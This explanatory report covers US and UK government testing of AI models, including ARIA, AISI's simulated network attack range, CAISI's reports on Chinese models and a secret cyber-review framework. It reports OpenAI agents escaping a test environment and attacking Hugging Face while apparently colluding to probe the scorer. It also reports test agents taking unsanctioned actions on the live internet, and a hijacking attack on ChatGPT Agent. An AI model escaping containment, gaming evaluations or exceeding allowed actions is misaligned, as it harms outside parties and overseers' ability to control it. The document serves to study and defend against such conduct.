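- Field testing has people use it in the ordinary way, then asks them what they thought of the answers and what they would do next.

NIST couldn't give testers dangerous material or anyone's private data, so it used harmless stand-ins. In the TV Spoilers task, the application had to discuss a series up to a certain episode without revealing later events, much as a model should discuss biology without helping anyone make a weapon. In the Meal Planner task, it had to respect diets and allergies, which tested whether it served different groups equally well. The Pathfinder task tested whether it invented facts when giving travel advice.

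A guardrail could fail in two ways, by releasing something forbidden or by withholding something allowed. Counting both as failures is a good rule, because otherwise an application that refused every question would get a perfect score. Using TV spoilers as stand-ins for dangerous information provides weaker evidence, because developers work hard to stop their models from discussing nerve agents and probably much less hard to protect the ending of *Friends*. A model could easily fail one test and pass the other.

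*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Before each of the three tasks, field testers chatted with an application about a topic of their choice. Red teamers were told to make the travel planner state falsehoods confidently, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Seven annotators then marked 508 dialogues.

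Marking was difficult even with television plots. In the pilot report by NIST (2025), annotators who reached the question of whether a guardrail had failed answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide in another 111 cases (15%). Yes made up 29% of the clear answers, but 18% in a smaller set that NIST calls "calibrated". The smaller set may contain easier dialogues, so the lower share does not necessarily mean that the first annotators were too strict. The difference still suggests caution about any single failure rate from the pilot.

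NIST combined the annotators' marks and the testers' opinions into risk scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, called a measurement tree. The individual answers are at the bottom and each level summarises the one below, so a reader can trace a bad score down to the question that caused it. NIST's three published examples draw on 196 annotated sessions and the views of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

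| Level of testing | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall risk | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each column covers a different application doing a different task, and the scores have no margins of error, so NIST warns against ranking the three applications. Comparisons within a column are more useful.

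The overall score is the highest of the three above it. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, for which NIST had a script of only eight prompts. An average would have given 4.16. Taking the maximum makes sense for safety, since a good field test result shouldn't cancel out a serious failure elsewhere, but it also means the overall score can depend entirely on the smallest sample.

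Users of the meal planner were much happier with it than the annotators who marked the scripted test. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed problems, that the application may cope badly with automated single prompts, or that the script may not resemble real use. Some of the prompts read like fragments of a conversation (one complains about missing cheese), which fits the second and third explanations. The first would be the most worrying, because someone with coeliac disease could trust a recipe containing flour, report being satisfied, and then get ill from eating it.

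The TV guide shows a similar problem. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, yet annotators found some guardrail failures in the field tests. People who haven't seen an episode often can't recognise a spoiler for it. Testers also gave the guide only middling marks for helpfulness and completeness, so it may have withheld too much information as well. Claimants could likewise report that a benefit letter was confusing, but most couldn't tell if the amount was wrong.

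Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs. The pilot supports his view, although the tree still has a single number at the top, which most people will quote. ARIA doesn't certify products. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations themselves.

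In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a conference in Virginia spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise linked to ARIA and found 139 new ways to make them fail. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reported that the government never released the results. NIST could have published the general types of failure, which agencies need to know when choosing a product, even if it had good reason to withhold working attacks.

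### Farms, roads and other sector testbeds

Sector testbeds are more realistic because they test AI in the places where people will use it. The idea predates the AI Action Plan, since President Biden's 2023 order on AI told NIST to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to make test environments available.

The NSF has made more progress so far. Besides its sites for agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems, it announced a $400 million national network of programmable cloud laboratories, where researchers can run experiments remotely through software. According to the Wilson Center, the NSF is paying $380 million and philanthropists the rest. The center's review of the Action Plan mentions no comparable testbeds from the Department of Energy. The department's contributions described in the review are mostly land for data centres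 and money for the electricity grid. Its national laboratories take part in TRAINS, but that work concerns national security.

Repeating a test is hardest in these fields. A weed-pulling robot might remove 95% of the weeds on a flat, dry test plot but do worse for a farmer with wet clay on a slope. A testbed farm can offer clay, slopes and several crops, but it gets only one growing season a year and can't reproduce the previous year's weather. If this year's version of the robot does better than last year's, the reason may just be that the weeds were smaller.

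Researchers can regain some of the control by recording what the robot's cameras saw and playing the recording to each new version. This works well for testing whether the software can tell a weed from a carrot, but badly for testing steering, because once the new version would have turned left where the old one went straight, the recording shows the wrong part of the field. Driverless cars pose the same problem. A sensible testbed would use recordings to reject bad versions cheaply, then test only the remaining few in the field or on the road.

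### A simulated network called "The Last Ones"

Some tests are too dangerous to run in a real setting. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can break into a computer network and move through it. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version did so in six of ten.

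The long chain makes this a hard test. If every step had the same chance of success and any failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish three times in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six times in ten. In real attempts, an agent can often go back and try something else, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can double the number of complete attacks. Testers should also record how far each attempt got, because a model that always fails at step 30 and one that always fails at step 2 both score zero out of ten.

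Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between 11% and 60% by the Wilson formula, and six in ten with a rate between 31% and 83%. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more would appear about one time in four. The newer version is probably better, but 20 attempts are far too few to show that it is twice as good.

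An attacker who can keep trying needs only one complete attack, but on a real network each failed attempt may have consequences. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, so nobody notices odd behaviour, blocks an account or disconnects a machine during the attack. An agent whose activity is easy to detect can carry on to step 32, when a competent security team might have stopped it at step 5. Real networks also change from day to day and may have no way through, whereas a simulated network must have one to measure progress. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on an undefended network, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against a well-defended company.

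The institute could add defenders to the network, but this would make the test somewhat harder to control. Human defenders learn from each attempt and get tired, so the defence would be different by the tenth attempt. Automated defences would behave the same way every time, but they would be less realistic, because a company's security staff do more than follow rules. Running the network with and without automated defences seems the best compromise, because the difference between the two results would show how much those defences help.

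### When an agent gets out

How much containment a testbed needs depends on what the AI can do. A model in AITE's public safety test sees three pictures and answers yes or no, so it could do little outside the test. An agent in a hacking test has tools, many hours to work and instructions to break into computer systems. If it reaches the internet, it may attack somebody who never agreed to take part.

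PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that AITE's launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

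That delay is at least as troubling as the escape. OpenAI was running the test, but the victim knew about the attack before OpenAI had traced it. A testbed needs monitoring at its boundary as well as of the activity inside.

METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that the barriers between agents had also failed. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, stronger containment around the simulated network would have solved only part of the problem.

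OpenAI moved to contain the agents. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. A pause gives engineers time to find the gaps, but its protection ends when testing resumes unless they have closed those gaps.

Government testers had failures too. In ten of 122 test runs by the UK government, or about one in twelve, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in total. At that rate, a laboratory doing 1,000 runs a month would have to investigate about 80 of them. Government bodies have argued, reasonably, that they should test dangerous capabilities because they have the expertise and no product to sell, but they also need containment at least as good as the companies'.

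Realism makes an agent harder to contain. Testers make an invented company look as real as they can, with staff, files and a website, so an agent that comes across a real company's website may have no reliable way to tell the two apart. Clear instructions about which targets are allowed will help, but testers shouldn't rely on them, because whether an agent follows instructions is part of what they are testing.

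The safest testbed has no internet connection and contains copies of the outside services an agent needs. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because an agent that would normally look something up can use only what the testers copied. An obviously sealed network may also make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. For hacking tests, the added safety seems well worth these drawbacks.

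If a test really does need a connection, several cheaper precautions can limit the damage:

- allow only a short list of outside addresses, and block everything else;
- use passwords and accounts that work only inside the testbed;
- keep the logs and the scoring software on machines the agents cannot reach;
- stop a run automatically when an agent tries to cross the boundary, and have somebody on duty who can stop all of them;
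- agree beforehand who will warn an outside organisation if something gets through.

Testers should also check the barriers with a harmless program before they bring in a capable agent, and again after every change to the testbed. The benefits office can run a similar check in an afternoon by replacing the link to the mail room with an empty folder, having the tool send 20 letters, and confirming that all 20 end up in the folder.

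## Testing a frontier model before and after release

The benefits office can test its tool at any time because it is paying for the model. CAISI often wants to test a model before its release, so it first needs the developer's consent.

### The agreements with developers

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would also study how to measure and reduce the models' risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda aren't legally binding.

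CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the AI Action Plan and the Commerce secretary's instructions. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* doesn't specify which terms changed, but it states that the agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research, and that experts from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS taskforce.

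NIST also announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST gave no breakdown, so the count may mix tests from before and after release, and a quick check of one skill may count the same as a month-long evaluation.

None of this gives CAISI the power to stop a release. If its testers find, days before a planned launch, that a model can break into well-defended networks, CAISI can warn the developer and other agencies, but the developer can still launch. Most developers would probably listen, since they would rather learn of a serious flaw from CAISI than from an attack.

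The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent agency, has stronger powers. In June 2026, citing national security, the department made Anthropic bar foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most capable models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A developer might reasonably wonder whether a bad result at CAISI could lead to a similar order. That gives CAISI's findings more weight but could also make companies less willing to share their models.

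### With safeguards and without

Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. When testers see only the public version and it doesn't answer a dangerous question, they can't easily tell whether the model lacks the information or the safeguards blocked the answer.

Take two invented models that CAISI tests on 100 tasks a criminal might want help with.

| Version tested | Tasks Model A completes | Tasks Model B completes |
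| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | 60 | 5 |
| Safeguards on, plain request | 2 | 2 |
| Safeguards on, best jailbreak | 25 | 4 |

Model A is dangerous if its safeguards fail or somebody steals it, while Model B can't do much harm in any version. The two look equally safe in their public versions, which each complete two tasks when asked plainly. Testing without safeguards shows how much harm is possible, and testing with them shows how much of that harm a member of the public could do. Model A's developer needs to work on its resistance to jailbreaks, and testers had to see the model with and without safeguards to know how much depended on that.

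Testing a model with its safeguards removed can mean several things. Some safeguards are filters around the model, which the developer can switch off, and others are refusals that the model learned in training. For the capability tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers used versions of three American models that had no filters but kept their trained refusals. If a model refused some of the hacking tasks, its score would understate its ability. OpenAI has given the UK institute "helpful-only" versions, which also lack some of the guardrails in the model itself.

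### From access to a score

Testers can get access to much more than a special version of the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the company gave the UK institute to test its safeguards against biological misuse: unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off parts of the system on request so that the testers could attack the rest separately.

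Testers with this much help find weaknesses faster, but some of those weaknesses would be very hard for an outsider to find. Testers may also come to depend on the developer. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" from companies, which explained what they expected the model to do. The official said agencies now felt ready to examine models themselves. That seems better, since a developer's explanation will tend to direct testers towards problems the developer already knows about.

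The testers then choose which risks to measure. CAISI concentrates on hacking, biology and chemistry, where a capable model could help a few people do a lot of damage. Hacking is the easiest of the three to test realistically, because a program can check whether an attack on a practice computer worked. In biology and chemistry, it isn't safe to let someone make something dangerous with the model's help, so testers mostly ask the model questions.

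The next step is elicitation, where small choices can affect the scores. When CAISI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 mathematics problems, it used a prompt recommended by the developer, Z.ai, that told the model how to format its answer. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. A hasty test of a dangerous skill could easily miss part of it in the same way.

CAISI also has to decide how long an agent may keep working. On two of its tests each agent gets a million "weighted tokens" per task, a token being a word or part of a word. Text the agent writes counts in full. Text it reads counts at 23% the first time, and everything it reads, repeats included, adds another 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 different ones and, by going back over its notes, reads 20 million in all would use

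200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens.

Giving each model the same budget makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't show what an attacker with more money could achieve. Evaluators have allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network "The Last Ones".

Scoring a model's answer to a question about a pathogen is harder than checking whether it found a password hidden on a server. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model complies and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the answer is accurate. A model that invents a laboratory procedure could therefore look more dangerous than it is. The test is still useful for judging safeguards, because a developer shouldn't rely on its model's errors to prevent misuse.

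### Faults found and fixed

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and software for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the product worked, and the team later attacked the released version.

The team found two fairly traditional security flaws. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked them. The team then got past those protections by combining the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. This attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

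A security team that checked only the software might have dismissed the two flaws, and one that checked only the model probably wouldn't have looked for them. This is a good reason to test the whole product, even though doing so requires people with both kinds of expertise. It is also a reason to keep testing after launch, because early access alone doesn't seem to have been enough to find the problem.

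The UK institute's work with OpenAI was less dramatic but went on for longer. From May to August 2025 the two teams met about once a week while the institute looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards on many different requests. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. (It had switched off bans for the testers.)

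This is OpenAI's account, and a company has little reason to publicise faults it decided to leave alone. UK AISI, however, welcomed it and a similar one by Anthropic as examples of how governments and companies can find and fix weaknesses together. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both bodies access at several stages of a model's development. Early testing helps because a developer can change a half-finished safeguard much more easily than one that millions of people already use.

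### The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's tests of Chinese models are better documented. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its results on 1 May. DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model, meaning its Chinese developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough computing power can run it. CAISI ran it on rented cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

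CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's combined estimate in the last row.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
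| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined estimate | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

All four models score at least 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests hardly separate them. DeepSeek V4 does much worse than the leading American models on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line tool (a program that people operate by typing commands) in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

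DeepSeek V4 scores 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but only 44% on PortBench, which is private. This drop doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek trained its model on the public questions, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, drops by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may simply be harder for models at this level. DeepSeek V4 also does badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so secrecy can't explain all of its low scores.

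To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a version of item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students and exam questions. As in the simple version of the method in NIST AI 800-3, the result depends on the model's ability θ minus the task's difficulty δ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results. The chart behind CAISI's estimate covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Its five fields have equal weight, so a field doesn't count for more because it has more benchmarks.

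CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The gap in benchmark scores can be much smaller when most tasks are either very easy or very hard for both models. If DeepSeek V4 had a 99% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 1% chance for each of the rest, it would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score only about 56%.

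A single score only roughly approximates a model's ability in this case. DeepSeek V4 beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience but trails it by 14 points or more on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. Somebody who wants help with science problems would learn more from the individual test results than from the overall score.

CAISI's main finding was that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked comparable to American models only two months old.

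The eight-month figure is less precise than it looks. CAISI gives the combined score a margin of error of 28 points, which would equal about two weeks if the frontier had risen 460 points in eight months. The choice of benchmarks mattered far more, since it accounts for the six-month difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. CAISI committed to its tests beforehand, which is a good safeguard against picking ones that make a rival look bad. However, its chart comparing its results with DeepSeek's shows only the CAISI benchmarks on which the model lags.

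DeepSeek V4 did better on cost. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that wasn't much worse or much more expensive per token. DeepSeek V4 leads by 51 points on the combined scale, which is within the margin of error, so the comparison is fair. It was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI left out two benchmarks, one because its method couldn't handle the scoring and the other because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

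These figures cover only tasks that both models solved. A buyer also pays for failed attempts, so a model that works for an hour before failing could look cheaper than it is. Which model is cheaper also depends on the type of work. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for new text the model reads, $0.0145 for text it has recently read, and $3.48 for text it writes. OpenAI charged $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 for the same three. An agent that repeatedly rereads its notes will often be cheaper with DeepSeek. The benefits office would have the model read a long case file once and write a short letter. With 20,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, each letter would cost about 3.8 cents with DeepSeek V4 and about 2 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

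CAISI notes that it estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks and that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and budgets. It also averages ARC-AGI-2 results differently from that test's official method. The report doesn't cover safeguards or dangerous biology and chemistry, so it is a guide to the model's capabilities rather than its safety.

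### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI did test safeguards for its next report, which covered GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed those models by about six months overall and four months in hacking.

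The drop from eight months for DeepSeek V4 to six for GLM-5.2 doesn't establish that the gap is shrinking, because CAISI changed its tests between the two reports. The new report drops the test of abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly, and adds ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. On the eight benchmarks used for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 leads by seven points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and the two are within about two points of each other on the rest. On cyber tasks, though, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK institute had found a shrinking gap that year between open-weight and closed models.

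GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best, but the answers often became less detailed. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks step by step in ten ExploitBench tasks, without an openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

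GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking. None of 31 public attacks succeeded in CAISI's simulated office. When CAISI's software adapted attacks to the model, it resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models.

CAISI tested the safeguards of American models with their developers' filters on. It tested GLM-5.2's safeguards without any added filters, as somebody who downloads the model would use it. That comparison is realistic, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's own service, which CAISI didn't test. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its trained refusals, so these results show only how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse through prompts.

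Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards, so buyers would have had only its claims about coding. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found the model well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The test of Kimi K3 was quicker and narrower. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes could run only a selection of hacking tests.

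| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given as one figure |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target | not given separately | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on ExploitBench, running arbitrary code on the target, but it completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. These results are compatible because "The Last Ones" is a weakly defended network built with a route through it, while ExploitBench requires attacks on a modern browser. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network.

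The institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and warned that it was less certain than those for other models. The joint report doesn't explain why GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark when CAISI's report two weeks earlier gave it 21.4%. Kimi K3's lead of eight points is probably real, but a difference of two or three points between reports is too small to take seriously.

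TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back or force them to install a fix. A government test of an open-weight model therefore mainly serves to warn the people who defend networks, and even a few days' notice may help them.

### Why the published reports are mostly about Chinese models

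All three reports are about Chinese models, which some critics see as a sign of the centre's priorities. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) argued that the 2025 reorganisation shifted the centre away from working with universities and civil society and towards national security and American competitiveness. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites Wired's reporting that the institute's staff were encouraged to work on "America First" efforts.

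CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in 2025, gave the critics some support. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opens with the finding that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Adoption measures market success, and it is hard to see why a safety test should include it. The Department of Commerce also has a direct interest in the results. According to Straight Arrow News, the department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a list that would have barred Americans from using their software without a licence, though the administration dropped the idea.

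CAISI has a good practical reason to test these models, however. It can download an open-weight model, test it without permission, and publish the results without breaking a promise to the developer. To test an American company's unreleased model, it needs an agreement with the company, and it often sees trade secrets. Chinese open-weight models also deserve attention because American firms use them and nobody can withdraw them.

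The reports don't read like pure trade policy. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its closest American equivalent on most tests and praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and an agency that only wanted to discourage buyers would probably have left both findings out. The reports also give scores for American models, but only for comparison.

Still, ease of access can't fully explain the pattern. CAISI could test American models that are already on sale, or open-weight ones from American developers, and publish equally detailed reports. Agreements with developers don't necessarily prevent publication either. UK AISI lists joint evaluations with CAISI's predecessor in 2024 of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude model from Anthropic, both done before release and made public.

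CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's list of its publications up to June 2026 shows only those two and two on DeepSeek. That month White House officials told CAISI to pause publication of its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July. CAISI could best answer its critics by running the same tests on a current American model and reporting its weaknesses just as plainly.

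## Who should run the tests, and who may see the results

CAISI can't decide alone whether to publish such a report. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop releasing its assessments, soon after President Trump put security agencies in charge of measuring how well new models can hack. The terms for developers who take part in that scheme are secret. The British institute publishes more than CAISI does, and the EU can fine a developer that refuses a test.

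### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The White House order of 2 June gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers whose models do well in those tests. The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold to become a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director (the White House official responsible for cybersecurity policy), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

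Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give it to them on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January. The partners, perhaps a bank and a maker of control software for water plants, would then use the model to look for security flaws in their own systems. The order sets no date for the public release, so the whole wait could last much longer than a month.

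According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, a draft in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. In the example, the government could have had the model from 1 December under the draft, or from 15 February under the 14-day limit.

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or permit, so a developer can decline to take part, or release a model that worries the NSA. The law firm Ropes & Gray nonetheless called the order "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and pointed to the classified benchmarks and the government-managed review window. TechTarget questioned whether companies that sell to federal agencies, or want to, could refuse in practice. They might well worry about their next contract,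 even if nobody threatened them.

The scheme covers only hacking, whereas CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks. The order doesn't mention CAISI, but it gives the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role through the director of NIST. BGR notes that the May draft didn't include even this role.

### The secret framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. Four days later the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on 1 September. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) quoted the group's complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

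Protect Democracy feared that officials could speed up reviews for companies they liked and delay the others. TecnoAndroid reported that a judge had already found the administration's blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful, and that OpenAI had apparently agreed in private to limit its most advanced models to partners the government selected. The reviews may be fair, but a developer delayed a month by one can't tell whether its competitor was delayed too. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

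On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a blog about AI incidents and lawsuits, describes the government's index of the 60 withheld pages:

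- a seven-page framework dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Withholding the names seems reasonable, since a list of firms with access to an unreleased hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal the model.

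The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is weaker. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified material, yet TecnoAndroid had reported that only the benchmarking was classified. The government may have classified the framework later, or the text may contain some classified passages. If only some passages are classified, one would expect the government to release the rest, but it said it couldn't separate out any part. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments by early November.

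The messages to companies listed in the index begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. It seems the government was already approving trusted partners while it was still writing the terms of the scheme.

### How CAISI lost its director and its voice

CAISI's difficulties began before the order. In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign a few days into the job. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy in Trump's first term, took over.

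In May the Department of Commerce announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the announcement from its website within a week. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) could not give a reason for the removal. The Journal later found that White House officials had asked for it while they completed the executive order.

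By 9 June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order. Some in the administration resented this. They thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and that Cairncross wanted more say over testing. CAISI kept evaluating models internally.

CAISI was still publishing assessments after June. CAISI (2026) released its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after finishing it. UK AISI and CAISI released their report on Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which may well be true of the months after August.

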